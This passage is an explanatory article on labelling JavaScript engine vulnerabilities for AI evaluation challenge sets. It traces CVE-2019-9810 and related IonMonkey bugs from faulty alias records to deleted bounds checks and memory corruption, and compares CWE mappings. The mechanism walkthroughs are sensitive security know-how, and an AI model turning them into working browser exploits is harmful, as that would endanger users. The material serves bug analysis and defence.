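# Classifying JavaScript engine bugs that fit several vulnerability classes

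## JavaScript engines, their bugs and why bugs are sorted into classes

A JavaScript engine is the program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Chrome's engine is V8, Firefox's is SpiderMonkey and Safari's is JavaScriptCore. Security researchers sort the bugs they find in these engines into classes, which is hard because several classes can fit the same bug. An engineer who reads the faulty source code may call the bug a compiler error. A colleague who looks at the machine code the compiler produced may call it a missing bounds check, and someone with only a crash report may call it an out-of-bounds access. All three are right, which makes it difficult to count bugs by class or to test an AI system on them class by class.

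### How an engine runs a page's code

A JavaScript engine receives code as plain text and has to start running it while the user waits. *When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 241 engine vulnerabilities, divides the engine into six components. The parser turns the text into a tree that represents the program's structure. The bytecode generator turns the tree into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and the interpreter carries these out one at a time. The runtime contains the routines for built-in operations, such as sorting an array. The garbage collector frees the memory of objects that the program can no longer reach. The JIT ("just-in-time") compiler turns frequently run JavaScript into machine code while the program runs.

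Compiling takes time, so engines reserve it for code that runs often. SpiderMonkey counts how often execution enters a function or reaches the top of a loop. With the default settings given in Mozilla's *How SpiderMonkey Optimizes*, code moves from the plain interpreter to a faster one at a count of 10, to a simple compiler at 100 and to the optimising compiler at 1,500. Other engines have similar tiers. The lower tiers matter less here. JavaScriptCore's simplest compiler, for instance, emits a fixed template of machine code for each instruction without analysing how instructions affect one another. Optimising compilers do analyse this, and a mistake in that analysis can leave the program without a safety check.

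### Speculation, and checks that seem redundant

JavaScript programmers do not declare the types of their variables, so a compiler has little information about what an operation will do. WebKit's *Speculation in JavaScriptCore* illustrates this with the expression "a + b", which may mean adding two integers, adding two fractional numbers or joining two pieces of text. If a or b is an object, the expression may also run methods from the page's own code, which can do anything. Machine code that handled every case would be large and slow.

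So the engine speculates, based on the types it records while the interpreter runs a function. If a and b have been integers every time so far, the compiler generates code for integers only and puts a guard in front of it, a quick check that both values are still integers. When a guard fails, execution resumes at the same point in the slower version, which can handle any type. Engineers call this a bailout or a deoptimization. A wrong guess only slows the program down, as long as the guard is there to catch it.

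Guards also take time, and almost every operation in JavaScript can need one. A good part of an optimising compiler's work is check elimination, which means finding and deleting bounds checks and type checks that can never fail. A bounds check compares an index with the length of an array before the engine reads or writes that position. According to Mozilla's *MIR optimizations from a thousand feet*, a summary of SpiderMonkey's optimisation steps, the compiler may delete a bounds check if it can prove at compile time that the check cannot fail.

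A compiler can use range analysis to prove that a bounds check is unnecessary. It works out the smallest and largest values the index could take, and if that whole range falls inside the array, the check can never fail. A check is also unnecessary if the same check has already passed and nothing since then could have changed the result.

An example of the second kind of proof involves a function that reads the fifth element of an array, does something else, and then reads the fifth element again. Before each read, the engine checks that the array has at least five elements. If the function only adds two integers between the reads, the array's length cannot change, so the second check must give the same result as the first and the compiler may delete it. If the function instead calls another function that can remove elements, the array might have eight elements at the first read and three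 at the second. The compiler must then keep the second check, because nothing else stops the engine from reading past the end of the array.

To tell these cases apart, the compiler needs a record of what each operation may read or change. In JavaScriptCore, this record comes from a component called "clobberize", which lists the regions of memory that each instruction may read or write. These regions range from a single named property to "World", which covers everything. If an earlier instruction may write a region that a later one reads, the later one depends on it, and the compiler must keep them in order. In *FuzzJIT*, a paper on testing JIT compilers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the corresponding condition for repeated guards, which is that the compiler may drop the later guard only if it has captured the side effects of everything in between and none of them alters the guarded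 variables. They add that capturing side effects precisely is tricky because a function call can hide them.

A side-effect modelling error occurs when the compiler's record of an operation's effects leaves one out. *The V8 Sandbox*, a post by the V8 developers about containing the damage from engine bugs, gives an invented example. JavaScript lets an object supply its own routine for converting it to a number, and that routine can shorten an array. If the compiler's record lists the conversion as free of side effects, as integer addition is, the compiler deletes a check that was still needed, and the next access can land outside the array. Each of the names in the opening paragraph fits this bug, because the wrong record is a compiler error, the generated code lacks a bounds check, and the final access is out of bounds.

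The V8 developers also point out that the same mistake can occur with no compiler involved. A programmer writing a runtime routine by hand may overlook what the conversion can do and leave out the second check because the index was valid a few lines earlier. The missing check and the out-of-bounds access are the same as before, but the bug is no longer a compiler error, so the memory error alone is not enough to identify the cause.

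### The three memory errors

Three kinds of memory error account for most of the vocabulary.

An **out-of-bounds access** reads or writes memory outside an object or array, as when code reads the fifth element of an array that now has only three.

**Type confusion** is treating a value in memory as the wrong type. In *FUZZILLI* (2023), Groß and his co-workers describe an example they found in JavaScriptCore, CVE-2018-4233, in which the compiler merged several type guards even though the variable's type could change between them.

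A **use-after-free** occurs when code uses memory that the engine has already released. For instance, the garbage collector may reclaim an object that running code still refers to and then reads. A compiler can also cause this by wrongly omitting a write barrier, a small piece of code that records changes to the references between objects. The collector relies on these records to find the objects still in use, so it may miss one and reclaim it.

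Even under these definitions, a bug can fit more than one class. Compiled code often finds an object's property by its distance from the object's start, which depends on the object's layout. If the object has an unexpected layout, the code may write past the object's end. Ma and colleagues report such a bug in V8, CVE-2019-13728, in which a wrong assumption about a type led to out-of-bounds writes.

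Their study gives some idea of how common each error is. Sorting the 241 vulnerabilities by symptom, Ma and colleagues put 141 under one of the three memory errors:

| Engine | Out-of-bounds access | Type confusion | Use-after-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 25 | 15 | 4 |
| JavaScriptCore | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| SpiderMonkey | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| ChakraCore | 6 | 41 | 5 |
| All four | 49 | 67 | 25 |

Type confusion is the most common class only because the table includes ChakraCore, the engine Microsoft built for an earlier version of its Edge browser. Without ChakraCore, the totals are 43, 26 and 20, and out-of-bounds access leads. The researchers began with 1,215 candidates and kept recent, well-documented bugs that had a high severity score or had earned their finder a bounty, so the table may be a poor guide to other bugs.

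The other 100 vulnerabilities are perhaps harder to label. In 66 of them, the engine misbehaved without crashing, for example by computing a wrong result. Another 29 caused one of the engine's internal consistency checks to fail, and five had symptoms too unclear to categorize. A scheme with only the three memory errors as classes could not classify these bugs, at least until someone had worked out what they could lead to.

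The researchers then sorted the same 241 vulnerabilities by root cause, meaning the earliest defect in the engine's code without which the failure would not occur. The resulting categories were quite different from those in the first classification. Incorrect handling of types accounted for 31.54% of the vulnerabilities, incorrect handling of data structures for 29.46% and incorrect optimisation algorithms for 18.67%, with the rest spread over smaller categories. Every bug in the study therefore has two correct classifications.

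### What classes are for

A vulnerability class is a named group of vulnerabilities that share some property. People name classes after the programmer's mistake, the component at fault, the missing check or the memory error, and sometimes mix these kinds of names in one list.

Many people meet these names in a CVE record, the public entry that identifies one disclosed vulnerability under a number such as CVE-2018-4233. Records often include a class from CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, but they are much better for identifying a bug than for describing it. Ma and colleagues could not rely on them to tell which bugs were in the engine, because records for SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore usually appear under the browser's name. A search for "Firefox" returned 3,329 records and one for "Safari" 1,440, most of them about other parts of the browser, so the researchers had to follow the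 links to the bug trackers to find the affected component. For JavaScriptCore, where many reports are private, the usual sources yielded only 10 records. Searching the public tracker of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, brought the total to 78.

Developers use classes to decide where to look for the next bug. Wang and colleagues studied the common root causes of known JIT bugs, identified five kinds of program element that compilers tend to get wrong, and built a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs) that favours those elements. In a month it found 33 new bugs in four engines. It is unclear how much the classes contributed, because the fuzzer also had a better way of detecting failures. It compared a program's results before and after compilation instead of relying on crashes. Memory-error classes probably could not have guided the choice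 of inputs, because a label such as "out-of-bounds access" does not identify which JavaScript feature the compiler handled wrongly.

A bug's class affects which protection is worth building, and "memory corruption" alone can be too broad a class to guide that choice. According to the V8 developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and 60% of these began in V8. The developers say that rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language such as Rust would help with its hand-written parts but would leave the JIT compiler exposed, since a compiler written in Rust can still analyze JavaScript incorrectly and emit unsafe machine code. *Sandboxing V8*, a set of slides by Groß, calls such bugs "2nd order vulnerabilities" because the memory corruption results from an earlier logic error.

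Switching off the JIT compiler would not eliminate the problem either. The V8 developers say that roughly half of the bugs discovered and exploited in V8 were in its compilers, and the rest were in the runtime, interpreter, garbage collector or parser. Wang and colleagues report that JIT bugs outnumbered parser and interpreter bugs by about four to one in Project Zero's reports over the four years to 2021. The two figures are closer than they seem, because the second leaves out the runtime and garbage collector, and because researchers were putting more effort into JIT compilers in those years. V8's developers chose to accept that corruption will happen inside the engine's own memory and to build a sandbox that keeps it from spreading. Most of the holes they have found in that sandbox are plain missing bounds checks and use-after-frees, which the ordinary remedies do fix, so the memory-error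 name is a good guide to repairing the sandbox, though a poor one for the compiler.

Evaluators of AI systems use bug classes to learn which kinds of bug a system can find, explain or repair. They test the system on a challenge set, which is a collection of known, patched bugs. A single score for the whole set doesn't show how results differ between kinds of bug, so evaluators may divide the set into strata, here groups of bugs given the same class, and report results for each stratum separately.

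Strata can be very small. The table above has only two out-of-bounds bugs from SpiderMonkey, so a system tested on that stratum could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. A larger stratum can mix bugs that require different skills, so its score may not show which of them a system can solve. Suppose a system solves 30 of 50 bugs labelled "out-of-bounds access" and 10 of 50 labelled "use-after-free". The higher score doesn't establish that the system is good at out-of-bounds bugs in general. Some of those 50 may be side-effect modelling errors, which require the system to follow a compiler's analysis across several stages, while others are checks that a programmer forgot in one runtime routine. The system might have solved nearly all of the forgotten checks and hardly any of the compiler errors.

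## Tracing a bug from its cause to the memory error

The different names for a bug describe different points between the faulty code and the crash. CVE-2019-9810 is a good example because its cause, patch and consequences are all public. Richard Zhu and Amat Cama used it to compromise Firefox at Pwn2Own 2019, a contest in which security researchers attack widely used software for prize money. The fault was in IonMonkey, SpiderMonkey's optimising compiler.

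### How CVE-2019-9810 lost its bounds check

The JavaScript method Array.prototype.slice copies part of an array into a new array. The bug appears in a function that writes to one array, calls slice on a second array, and then writes to the first array again at the same position. Each write needs a bounds check, but the second check is redundant if slice cannot change the first array's length. Slice seems unable to do so, because it only copies from a different array.

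Slice builds a new array to hold the copy, and JavaScript lets a page define its own type of array, with its own code for building new ones. Slice then runs the page's code, which may shorten the original array, so the compiler has to keep the second check.

IonMonkey answers such questions with alias information, its record of the memory that each instruction may read or write. doar-e's *A journey into IonMonkey*, a blog post that reconstructs the bug from the compiler's source code and debugging output, gives the record for slice. It listed writes to array elements and object fields, which include an array's length, but it was wrong about which objects those writes could affect. IonMonkey assumed that slice could change only the array being copied, so it treated a later read from an object of an unrelated type as independent of slice.

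The person who reported the bug to Mozilla wrote that the compiler's code declared slice to have no side effects. *The Story of Two Winning Pwn2Own JIT Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (Lotfi, 2019) more accurately describes the code as declaring "only limited side effects".

A wrong record does no harm until some part of the compiler relies on it. IonMonkey processes a function in 29 steps, two of which, run consecutively, matter here. The first, alias analysis, marks every read with the most recent write that might affect it. It should have marked the second read of the first array's length as depending on slice, but because of the wrong record, it gave that read the same mark as the read before slice. Alias analysis only adds these marks, so the function still had both bounds checks at this point.

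The next step, global value numbering, finds instructions that compute the same thing twice and keeps only the first. It treats two reads as the same if they have the same mark and inputs. Given the marks it received, it correctly replaced the second length read with the result of the first. The second bounds check then compared the same index with the same length as the first, so the compiler deleted it.

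The compiled function works correctly as long as slice runs no code from the page. If the page's code runs and shortens the first array, the unchecked second write can land outside the array.

Mozilla's patch deleted the special record for slice, so the compiler fell back on its default assumption that an instruction may write anything. The patch also stopped tying slice to one object. When doar-e compared the compiler's output before and after the patch, the reads following slice now depended on slice, which stops the compiler from merging them with the earlier reads. Correcting the record was enough to restore the bounds check, without any change to bounds checks or global value numbering, which is good evidence that the record was the root cause.

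### The names the bug collected

Each step gives the bug a different class:

| Step | What happens | Class at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Alias analysis | The compiler overlooks what slice can do to other arrays | Side-effect modelling error |
| Global value numbering | The compiler deletes a bounds check that the function still needs | Incorrect check elimination, or missing bounds check |
| Execution | The function writes past the end of the shortened array | Out-of-bounds access |

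All three classes appear in a single entry of Mozilla's security advisory. Mozilla (2019) titled the entry "IonMonkey MArraySlice has incorrect alias information" and added that this "may lead to missing bounds check and a buffer overflow". (MArraySlice is the compiler's internal name for the slice instruction, and a buffer overflow is an out-of-bounds write.)

Other organisations kept only part of this description. The Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro programme through which Zhu and Cama reported the bug, mentions slice and compiled code in its advisory, but the only error it describes is a write past the end of an allocated buffer. Mozilla entered the cause as free text in the problem-type field of the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE 2019 9810*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes CVE records and adds its own classification. Its *CVE-2019-9810 Detail* lists the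 bug under CWE-119, a broad category for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer. A person who sorts bugs by CWE will therefore file this one under its memory error rather than its cause.

The bug was nearly given a fourth, incorrect label. In *ZDI-CAN-8368 IonMonkey MArraySlice has incorrect alias information*, the discussion of the bug in Mozilla's tracker, a tester reported a version of the bug that crashed inside the garbage collector. He also ran a tool that searches past versions of the engine for the change that introduced a failure, and it identified a recent change to memory management. Jan de Mooij, who wrote the patch, thought this was a false positive because the change had probably only altered which data the stray write damaged. The developers traced the flaw, which was present in every supported version of Firefox, to a different change.

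Tracing the bug shows that it isn't a garbage-collection bug, although someone who had only that crash might reasonably have called it one. Tracing doesn't rule out any of the three labels in the table. Mozilla eventually filled in the tracker's root-cause field with "Coding: Logical Error", which is also true but would fit almost any compiler bug.

### The same mistake under another label

In January 2020, Mozilla patched CVE-2019-17026, another IonMonkey bug, which attackers were already exploiting. Mozilla (2020) titled it "IonMonkey type confusion with StoreElementHole and FallibleStoreElement", after two instructions that write a value into an array. Its description begins with the same words as the one for CVE-2019-9810, "Incorrect alias information in IonMonkey JIT compiler", but ends with "could lead to a type confusion". The copy of the CVE record in CIRCL's *CVE-2019-17026 (GCVE-0-2019-17026)*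 (2020) lists CWE-843, the class for type confusion.

The engineers made the same mistake in both bugs, although someone sorting by CWE would put them in different classes. Van Amerongen (2020) examined the patch in *Exploiting CVE-2019-17026* and found that the old record for both instructions covered array elements and object fields, as the record for slice had. Mozilla fixed both bugs by deleting the special record so that the default applied.

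The labels can differ because a wrong side-effect record can lead the compiler to delete different checks. The compiler establishes facts about a program before it reaches the instruction with the wrong record, and it keeps relying on them afterwards. If the outdated fact is an array's length, the compiler may delete a bounds check, which leads to an out-of-bounds access. If it is an object's type, the compiler may delete a type check, which leads to type confusion. If it is a number that the program has stored, the function returns the wrong number and no memory error follows.

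Two analyses of CVE-2019-17026 illustrate this. *CVE-2019-17026* (Groß, 2020) includes a short test in which a function should return 1337 but returns 42, because the compiled code reuses a value it read before the write. The test shows that the record was wrong without causing a memory error. Van Amerongen shows that the compiler could also delete a bounds check, allowing an out-of-bounds access. This depended on how the program had created its arrays, which affected whether the compiler treated two instructions as possibly involving the same array. Mozilla's label of type confusion is therefore correct but incomplete.

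By the same reasoning, CVE-2019-9810 could probably have led to type confusion in a suitable program, although doar-e traced only the lost bounds check. This is more plausible given a similar bug described in *The Mysterious Realm of JavaScriptCore* (Sion, 2021). The compiler's record left out the side effects of "instanceof", an operator that tests what kind of object a value is. The compiler could then drop a guard it still needed, which caused type confusion.

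Two bugs with the same label can also have unrelated causes. The Firefox update that fixed CVE-2019-9810 also fixed CVE-2019-9813, which Mozilla called a type confusion. Lotfi traces it to a 2017 change that stopped the engine from copying a flag about an object's properties in certain circumstances. As a result, compiled code lacked a check on the object's layout. The engine had failed to keep type information up to date, and the bug did not involve a wrong record of what an instruction could do. A stratum called "type confusion" would still contain both CVE-2019-9813 and CVE-2019-17026, and exclude CVE-2019-9810.

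The cause of CVE-2019-9810 was more useful for finding similar bugs than the label "out-of-bounds access", which would have been much harder to turn into a list of instructions to check. While fixing the bug, Mozilla's developers searched for other instructions that had a narrow record but could call into parts of the engine that run a page's code. They listed 23 candidates, including slice, and after further checks concluded that the others were safe. They then checked a second list of operations that the first search could have missed and again found nothing of concern. Neither list includes the two instructions behind CVE-2019-17026. Groß suspects that whoever found the later bug was looking for more instances of this well-known class.

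### Writing the path down as a trigger chain

Ma and colleagues propose a formal way to write the route from a cause to a memory error. They define a trigger chain as the sequence

⟨R, P₀, S₀, P₁, S₁, …, Pₙ, Sₙ⟩

where R is the root cause and P₀ is the phase of the engine in which the problem first appears. Each S is the symptom that follows the phase before it, and each later P is a phase affected by the preceding symptom. The last symptom, Sₙ, must be a memory error. Both R and the symptoms come from the study's lists of causes and symptoms.

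The study does not work through CVE-2019-9810, but the bug fits the definition:

- **R:** IonMonkey's record for slice leaves out its possible effects on other objects.
- **P₀, alias analysis. S₀:** the compiler fails to mark the second length read as depending on slice.
- **P₁, global value numbering. S₁:** the compiler deletes the second bounds check.
- **P₂, execution. S₂:** the function writes outside the array.

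Unlike a single label, this form lists all three class names in order. It also makes it easier to see where two people disagree. If one writes "side-effect modelling error" and the other writes "out-of-bounds access", they may agree on every step of the chain and have only named different steps.

People using the notation still have to make some choices. In the study's list of symptoms, S₀ and S₁ would both count as "erroneous functionality", meaning that the engine misbehaves without crashing, so the standard vocabulary doesn't distinguish a missing dependency from a missing check. The phases are also open to interpretation. Ma and colleagues list common-subexpression elimination, which reuses an earlier result instead of recalculating it, and bounds-check elimination as separate phases, but global value numbering did both here. One person might therefore write P₁ as common-subexpression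 elimination and another as bounds-check elimination, and someone working from a less detailed analysis might leave out alias analysis.

A trigger chain also requires evidence of a memory error. Groß's test for CVE-2019-17026 ends with a wrong number, so that test alone would not complete the chain. A second program, such as the ones Van Amerongen describes, is needed to show the memory error.

### How often bugs take several steps

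Ma and colleagues built their chains from the 75 of their 241 vulnerabilities that had a working proof of concept (a program that demonstrates the bug) or a publicly documented exploit. Four members of the team ran each program and followed the failure from the root cause, through each phase, to the final symptom. In 32 cases, the root cause led to a memory error in a single phase. The other 43 took several phases, and the team sorted them into 22 patterns, about two bugs per pattern, so there is no standard route that most bugs follow.

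The most common event along the way was the removal of something that kept memory safe. This happened in 30 of the 43 multi-step cases, which the study divides by what misled the compiler:

| What the compiler got wrong | What it removed | Resulting memory error | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of values a number could take | Bounds check | Out-of-bounds access | 16 |
| The type of a value | Type check | Type confusion | 12 |
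| The behaviour of the garbage collector | Write barrier | Use-after-free | 2 |

CVE-2019-9810 does not fit neatly into any of these rows, because the compiler deleted a bounds check as a duplicate rather than miscalculating the range of the index. There may be similar cases among the 43. Elsewhere in the study, Ma and colleagues report that 86.96% of the multi-step out-of-bounds bugs involved a wrongly removed bounds check. That is 20 bugs out of 23, four more than the 16 in the table. The study does not explain the difference, but checks deleted for reasons other than a range error would account for it.

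A label such as "missing bounds check" would cover many of the chains in these figures, but it describes the middle of a chain, which can change when developers alter the engine. In V8, CVE-2019-5782 began with an error in range analysis that caused the compiler to delete a bounds check. The developers fixed that error and then, in February 2019, strengthened bounds-check elimination so that errors of this kind could no longer have the same effect. Later that year, another range-analysis error, CVE-2019-13764, led to the same memory error, an out-of-bounds access, through the calculation of an array's length instead of a deleted bounds check.

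The 75 bugs, 43 of which take several steps, are not representative of all engine bugs. The researchers started with 241 vulnerabilities that already leaned towards severe, well-documented bugs, then kept only the 75 that had a demonstration. Both steps favour bugs that somebody had a reason to study closely. The requirement for a demonstration also guarantees that every chain ends in a memory error, because the researchers wanted bugs that people had shown to be exploitable. It excludes bugs that only produce wrong results or that nobody managed to exploit.

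The same caution applies to the finding that 39 of the 43 multi-step bugs (about 91%) involved the JIT compiler. This figure excludes the 32 direct cases, and one would expect compilers to dominate any group of multi-step bugs because they work in many phases, each of which relies on earlier ones. The study does show that long chains are common among bugs with good public demonstrations. Evaluators are likely to choose many of the same bugs for a challenge set, since they also need bugs they can reproduce.

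### A longer chain and a shorter one

CVE-2020-9802, in JavaScriptCore, also ends with a missing bounds check and an out-of-bounds access, but it has a different cause from CVE-2019-9810. Groß (2020) found it while looking for compiler bugs that his own fuzzer would struggle to detect, and traced it to incorrect common-subexpression elimination. According to Ma and colleagues, this mistake produces a wrong numerical result, which range analysis then uses to compute a wrong range of possible values. Bounds-check elimination relies on that range and deletes a necessary check, so the program accesses memory outside the array.

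The compiler therefore removes the bounds check two phases after the original mistake. The bug could accurately be called an optimisation error, a range-analysis error, a missing bounds check or an out-of-bounds access. Calling it a "range-analysis error" groups it with bugs that are usually caused by the range analysis itself, but here the analysis received an incorrect number. The mistake to repair is one phase earlier, in common-subexpression elimination.

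CVE-2019-13728, the V8 bug in which a wrong assumption about a type led to out-of-bounds writes, has a much shorter chain from cause to memory error. It involves regular-expression objects, which JavaScript uses to search text. According to Ma and colleagues, V8 checked only the object's general type and assumed that if its search method was unmodified, its layout was also unchanged. When the layout had changed, compiled code still used the old positions and wrote outside the object.

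This bug is hard to label, even though its cause is close to the memory error, because the same write is both a type confusion and an out-of-bounds access. Ma and colleagues classify the cause as incorrect type handling and describe the result as out-of-bounds writes. A scheme that allows only one memory error per bug needs a rule for such cases.

### Four situations that all look like ambiguity

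Labels for these bugs can be uncertain for four different reasons, which call for different responses.

| Situation | Example | Would a complete trace settle the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Several true labels along one chain | CVE-2019-9810 | No, someone must choose which step to name |
| One cause with alternative consequences | CVE-2019-17026, as type confusion or out-of-bounds access | Only for the program traced |
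| Two defects needed together | CVE-2019-17026, with its wrong record and negative index | No, someone must decide which defect counts as the root cause |
| Missing evidence | The exploit used in the CVE-2019-17026 attacks | Yes |

The facts of CVE-2019-9810 are clear, and "side-effect modelling error" and "out-of-bounds access" are both correct labels for it because they describe successive steps of the same failure. Further research into the bug will not rule either out. CVE-2020-9802 is similar but has more steps that could be labelled. CVE-2019-13728 is a compressed version of the pattern, since its two memory-error labels describe a single write.

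In CVE-2019-17026, "type confusion" and "out-of-bounds access" describe different consequences of the same wrong record. A program that demonstrates one need not demonstrate the other, so the label for the memory error may depend on which program someone runs, even though the label for the cause stays the same. Listing every known consequence would help, though the list could grow as researchers find new ones.

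The root cause is the earliest necessary defect, but some failures require more than one defect. Groß points out that IonMonkey already guarded against the most obvious way for an array write to run a page's code. CVE-2019-17026 bypassed that guard because the two instructions also accepted negative indices. JavaScript treats a negative index as an ordinary named property, and a page can attach its own code to writes to that property.

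Mozilla fixed the bug by correcting the record of the instructions' effects, but making the instructions reject negative positions would also have prevented the failure. Someone who considers the missing rejection the defect might label the bug a missing input check. There is a reasonable case against that label, since JavaScript allows writes to a property called "-1" and the instructions carried them out correctly. The compiler also consults the record before the program uses a negative position, so the record comes earlier in the chain. But a labeller has to make that argument, because showing that a repair would have stopped the failure doesn't distinguish between the two repairs.

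A failure can depend on a condition that is not a second defect. The failure in CVE-2019-9810 happens only if the page also supplies its own code for building arrays, but JavaScript requires engines to support this feature, so it is not a fault in the engine.

Sometimes a bug has a definite class, but the labeller lacks the evidence to identify it. The description in NVD's *CVE-2020-9802 Detail* says only "A logic issue was addressed with improved restrictions" and lists the Apple products that received the fix, which is not enough to derive a useful class. In September 2020, Groß published an account of the cause and the memory error, which resolved the uncertainty without any change to the class definitions.

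The gap for CVE-2019-17026 is smaller but has lasted longer. Groß had no copy of the exploit and inferred the cause from the patch. His inference is strong, since his test fails on vulnerable versions as he predicted. He could only suggest that the exploit method was "most likely similar" to that of earlier bugs of the same type. A labeller can therefore record the side-effect modelling error and the two possible memory errors with some confidence, but should mark the exploit path as unknown.

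## Deciding what the class label should name

Even a complete trace of CVE-2019-9810 leaves several correct labels, so the people preparing an evaluation have to decide which part of a failure the class should name. There are four main candidates:

| What the label names | Label for CVE-2019-9810 | Question it helps with | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Side-effect modelling error | What did the developers get wrong, and where else might they have done it? | Engine developers and people looking for similar bugs |
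| Lost check | Missing bounds check | Which protection failed? | Developers who harden the compiler |
| Memory error | Out-of-bounds access | What can the bug do to memory? | People who rank bugs by urgency or design sandboxes |
| Component | Optimising compiler | Which code needs repair? | The team that assigns the repair |

The component is usually the easiest to identify, because a patch changes files in a particular part of the engine. It is also the broadest, since "compiler bug" would group side-effect modelling errors with range-analysis errors.

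A crash report may show the memory error without any study of the source code, but the error can depend on which build of the engine someone ran. Ma and colleagues recorded 29 "validation failures", in which one of the engine's internal consistency checks stopped the program. V8 and SpiderMonkey have especially strict checks in their debug builds, which developers use for testing. The researchers report that 19 of the 29 bugs (65.5%) can become memory errors in the release builds that ordinary users run. Two people could therefore run the same program on different builds of the same engine and label the bug differently, one as a "validation failure" and the other as an "out-of-bounds access".

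Labeling a bug by its missing check helps someone decide which part of a compiler to strengthen. However, "missing bounds check" covers both checks that the compiler deleted and checks that a programmer never wrote. Some bugs involve no missing check, such as a use-after-free caused by an omitted write barrier.

The root cause stays the same across builds and test programs. But identifying it requires the most evidence, and when a failure depends on two defects, the labeller has to argue for one of them.

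An evaluator could reasonably want any of these labels. If the AI system has to explain or repair a bug, the root cause is probably the best guide to the skill it needs. If it only has to find an input that crashes the engine, the memory error is closer to what the test measures.

### What CWE means by a root cause

The class label should apparently name the root cause, because MITRE tells people to choose CWE entries on that basis. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* (March 2024) distinguishes a weakness, such as "missing authentication", from an attack prerequisite, such as "unauthenticated remote attacker", and a technical impact, such as "execute malicious code". Only the weakness should determine the CWE entry.

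This rules out labels such as "code execution" but not memory errors, since MITRE's own examples of weakness language include both "improper bounds check" and "stack-based buffer overflow". In many programs the difference between the two hardly matters, because the overflow happens a line or two after the missing check. In a JavaScript engine, though, the memory error may come several phases after the mistake, so an entry can count as a weakness in MITRE's sense without describing the earliest defect.

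CWE had 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, which MITRE announced in *News & Events* (2026). They have four levels of abstraction, and the branch of the catalogue that deals with compiler optimisation has an entry at each:

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pillar, the most abstract | CWE-435, Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities |
| Class | CWE-1038, Insecure Automated Optimizations |
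| Base | CWE-733, Compiler Optimization Removal or Modification of Security-critical Code |
| Variant, the most specific | CWE-14, Compiler Removal of Code to Clear Buffers |

MITRE wants people to use base and variant entries whenever possible, and class entries only when nothing more specific is accurate. ("Class" here means a level of the catalogue, not a vulnerability class in general.) Every entry also has a usage status: allowed, allowed with careful review, discouraged or prohibited. CWE-119, which NVD chose for CVE-2019-9810, is a class entry, so under these rules it is a fallback.

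CWE can also describe a sequence of weaknesses, which MITRE calls a chain. In MITRE's standard example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the calculation overflows, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The integer overflow is "primary" and the buffer overflow is "resultant". MITRE's *Chains and Composites* explains that CWE records such links between entries with the relationships "CanPrecede" and "CanFollow".

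The same weakness can be primary in one bug and resultant in another. MITRE's *CWE-843*, the entry for type confusion, allows for both and lists CWE-119 as a weakness that type confusion can precede. In CVE-2019-13728, V8 treated an object as if it had a different layout, which led to an out-of-bounds write. In CVE-2019-17026, a wrong side-effect record caused the type confusion. A database that lists only "CWE-843" for both bugs doesn't show this difference.

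### Fitting an alias-information error into CWE

Alias-information errors are hard to classify with the CWE catalogue because they lead to ordinary memory errors, but their cause is specific to compilers. CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, is accurate for CVE-2019-9810, but it describes only the final step and would be equally accurate for a bounds check that a programmer forgot in a runtime routine.

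CWE-843 applies when a program creates something as one type and later accesses it as an incompatible type. That definition matches Mozilla's description of CVE-2019-17026. It doesn't match the known trace of CVE-2019-9810, in which the compiler relied on an outdated length for an object that was still an array.

MITRE's *CWE-733* describes a different situation, although its title looks much more promising because the compiler did remove a security-critical check. In CWE-733, a developer builds a protection into a program and the compiler then removes it. In the main example, a C program reads a password, uses it and overwrites it with zeros. The compiler deletes the overwriting because the program never reads that memory again, so the password stays in memory. The rules of C allow this, whatever the programmer's reason for erasing the password.

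In CVE-2019-9810, the web page's author never wrote a bounds check. The engine added the check and then deleted it because of a bug in the engine. CWE-733 could still apply, since its description fits quite well if "developer" means the people who wrote the engine and "protection" means the bounds checks they designed it to insert.

The rest of the entry supports the narrower reading. MITRE places CWE-733 under a pillar for interactions between "correctly-behaving" entities, and IonMonkey wasn't behaving correctly. The only languages it lists are C, C++ and compiled languages in general. MITRE also considers the weakness impossible to detect without the source code, because only the source shows what the programmer meant to protect. By contrast, a short JavaScript test can expose an engine's faulty optimisation by returning a wrong number.

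At least one engine bug seems to have received this label anyway. The *CWE-733* page on the vulnerability site Radical Notion lists five CVE records, including CVE-2025-13024, a JIT miscompilation in a JavaScript engine. If that list is close to complete, people seldom use the entry, and searching for CWE-733 would find very few of the bugs in which a JIT compiler removed a check.

The parent entry, MITRE's *CWE-1038*, is broader. It covers products that optimise code automatically in a way that can have "an unintended side effect" and violate a security assumption. ("Side effect" has its everyday meaning here, not a compiler's record of what an instruction may change.) Taken alone, this description fits CVE-2019-9810 better than CWE-733's does. However, CWE-1038 is under the same "correctly-behaving" pillar, and one of its examples is Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit processor optimisations.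 MITRE allows the entry only with careful review and tells users to check first whether a more specific entry fits, which means considering CWE-733 again.

None of these entries describes a compiler incorrectly recording what an operation may change. The closest fit is probably a chain from CWE-733 to CWE-787. MITRE gives an example of a similar chain, in which a compiler removes an integer overflow check and so allows an out-of-bounds write. For CVE-2019-9810, such a chain would include the lost check and the memory error but omit the root cause. MITRE acknowledges that the catalogue has gaps and invites people to submit missing weaknesses.

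### A taxonomy made for engines

One might expect a taxonomy designed for JavaScript engines to do better. Ma and colleagues developed theirs from the 241 vulnerabilities themselves, with one list for causes and another for symptoms. The list of causes has six main categories. Some of these have subdivisions, which gives 15 categories at the lowest level:

| Main cause | Share of bugs | Subdivisions |
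|---|---|---|
| Incorrect type handling | 31.54% | Type conversion error; incorrect type consistency assumption; incorrect type speculation; type misuse |
| Incorrect data structure handling | 29.46% | Missing boundary or accessibility check; incorrect range speculation; incorrect boundary calculation; incorrect structure tracking; improper synchronisation of shared data |
| Incorrect optimisation algorithm | 18.67% | None |
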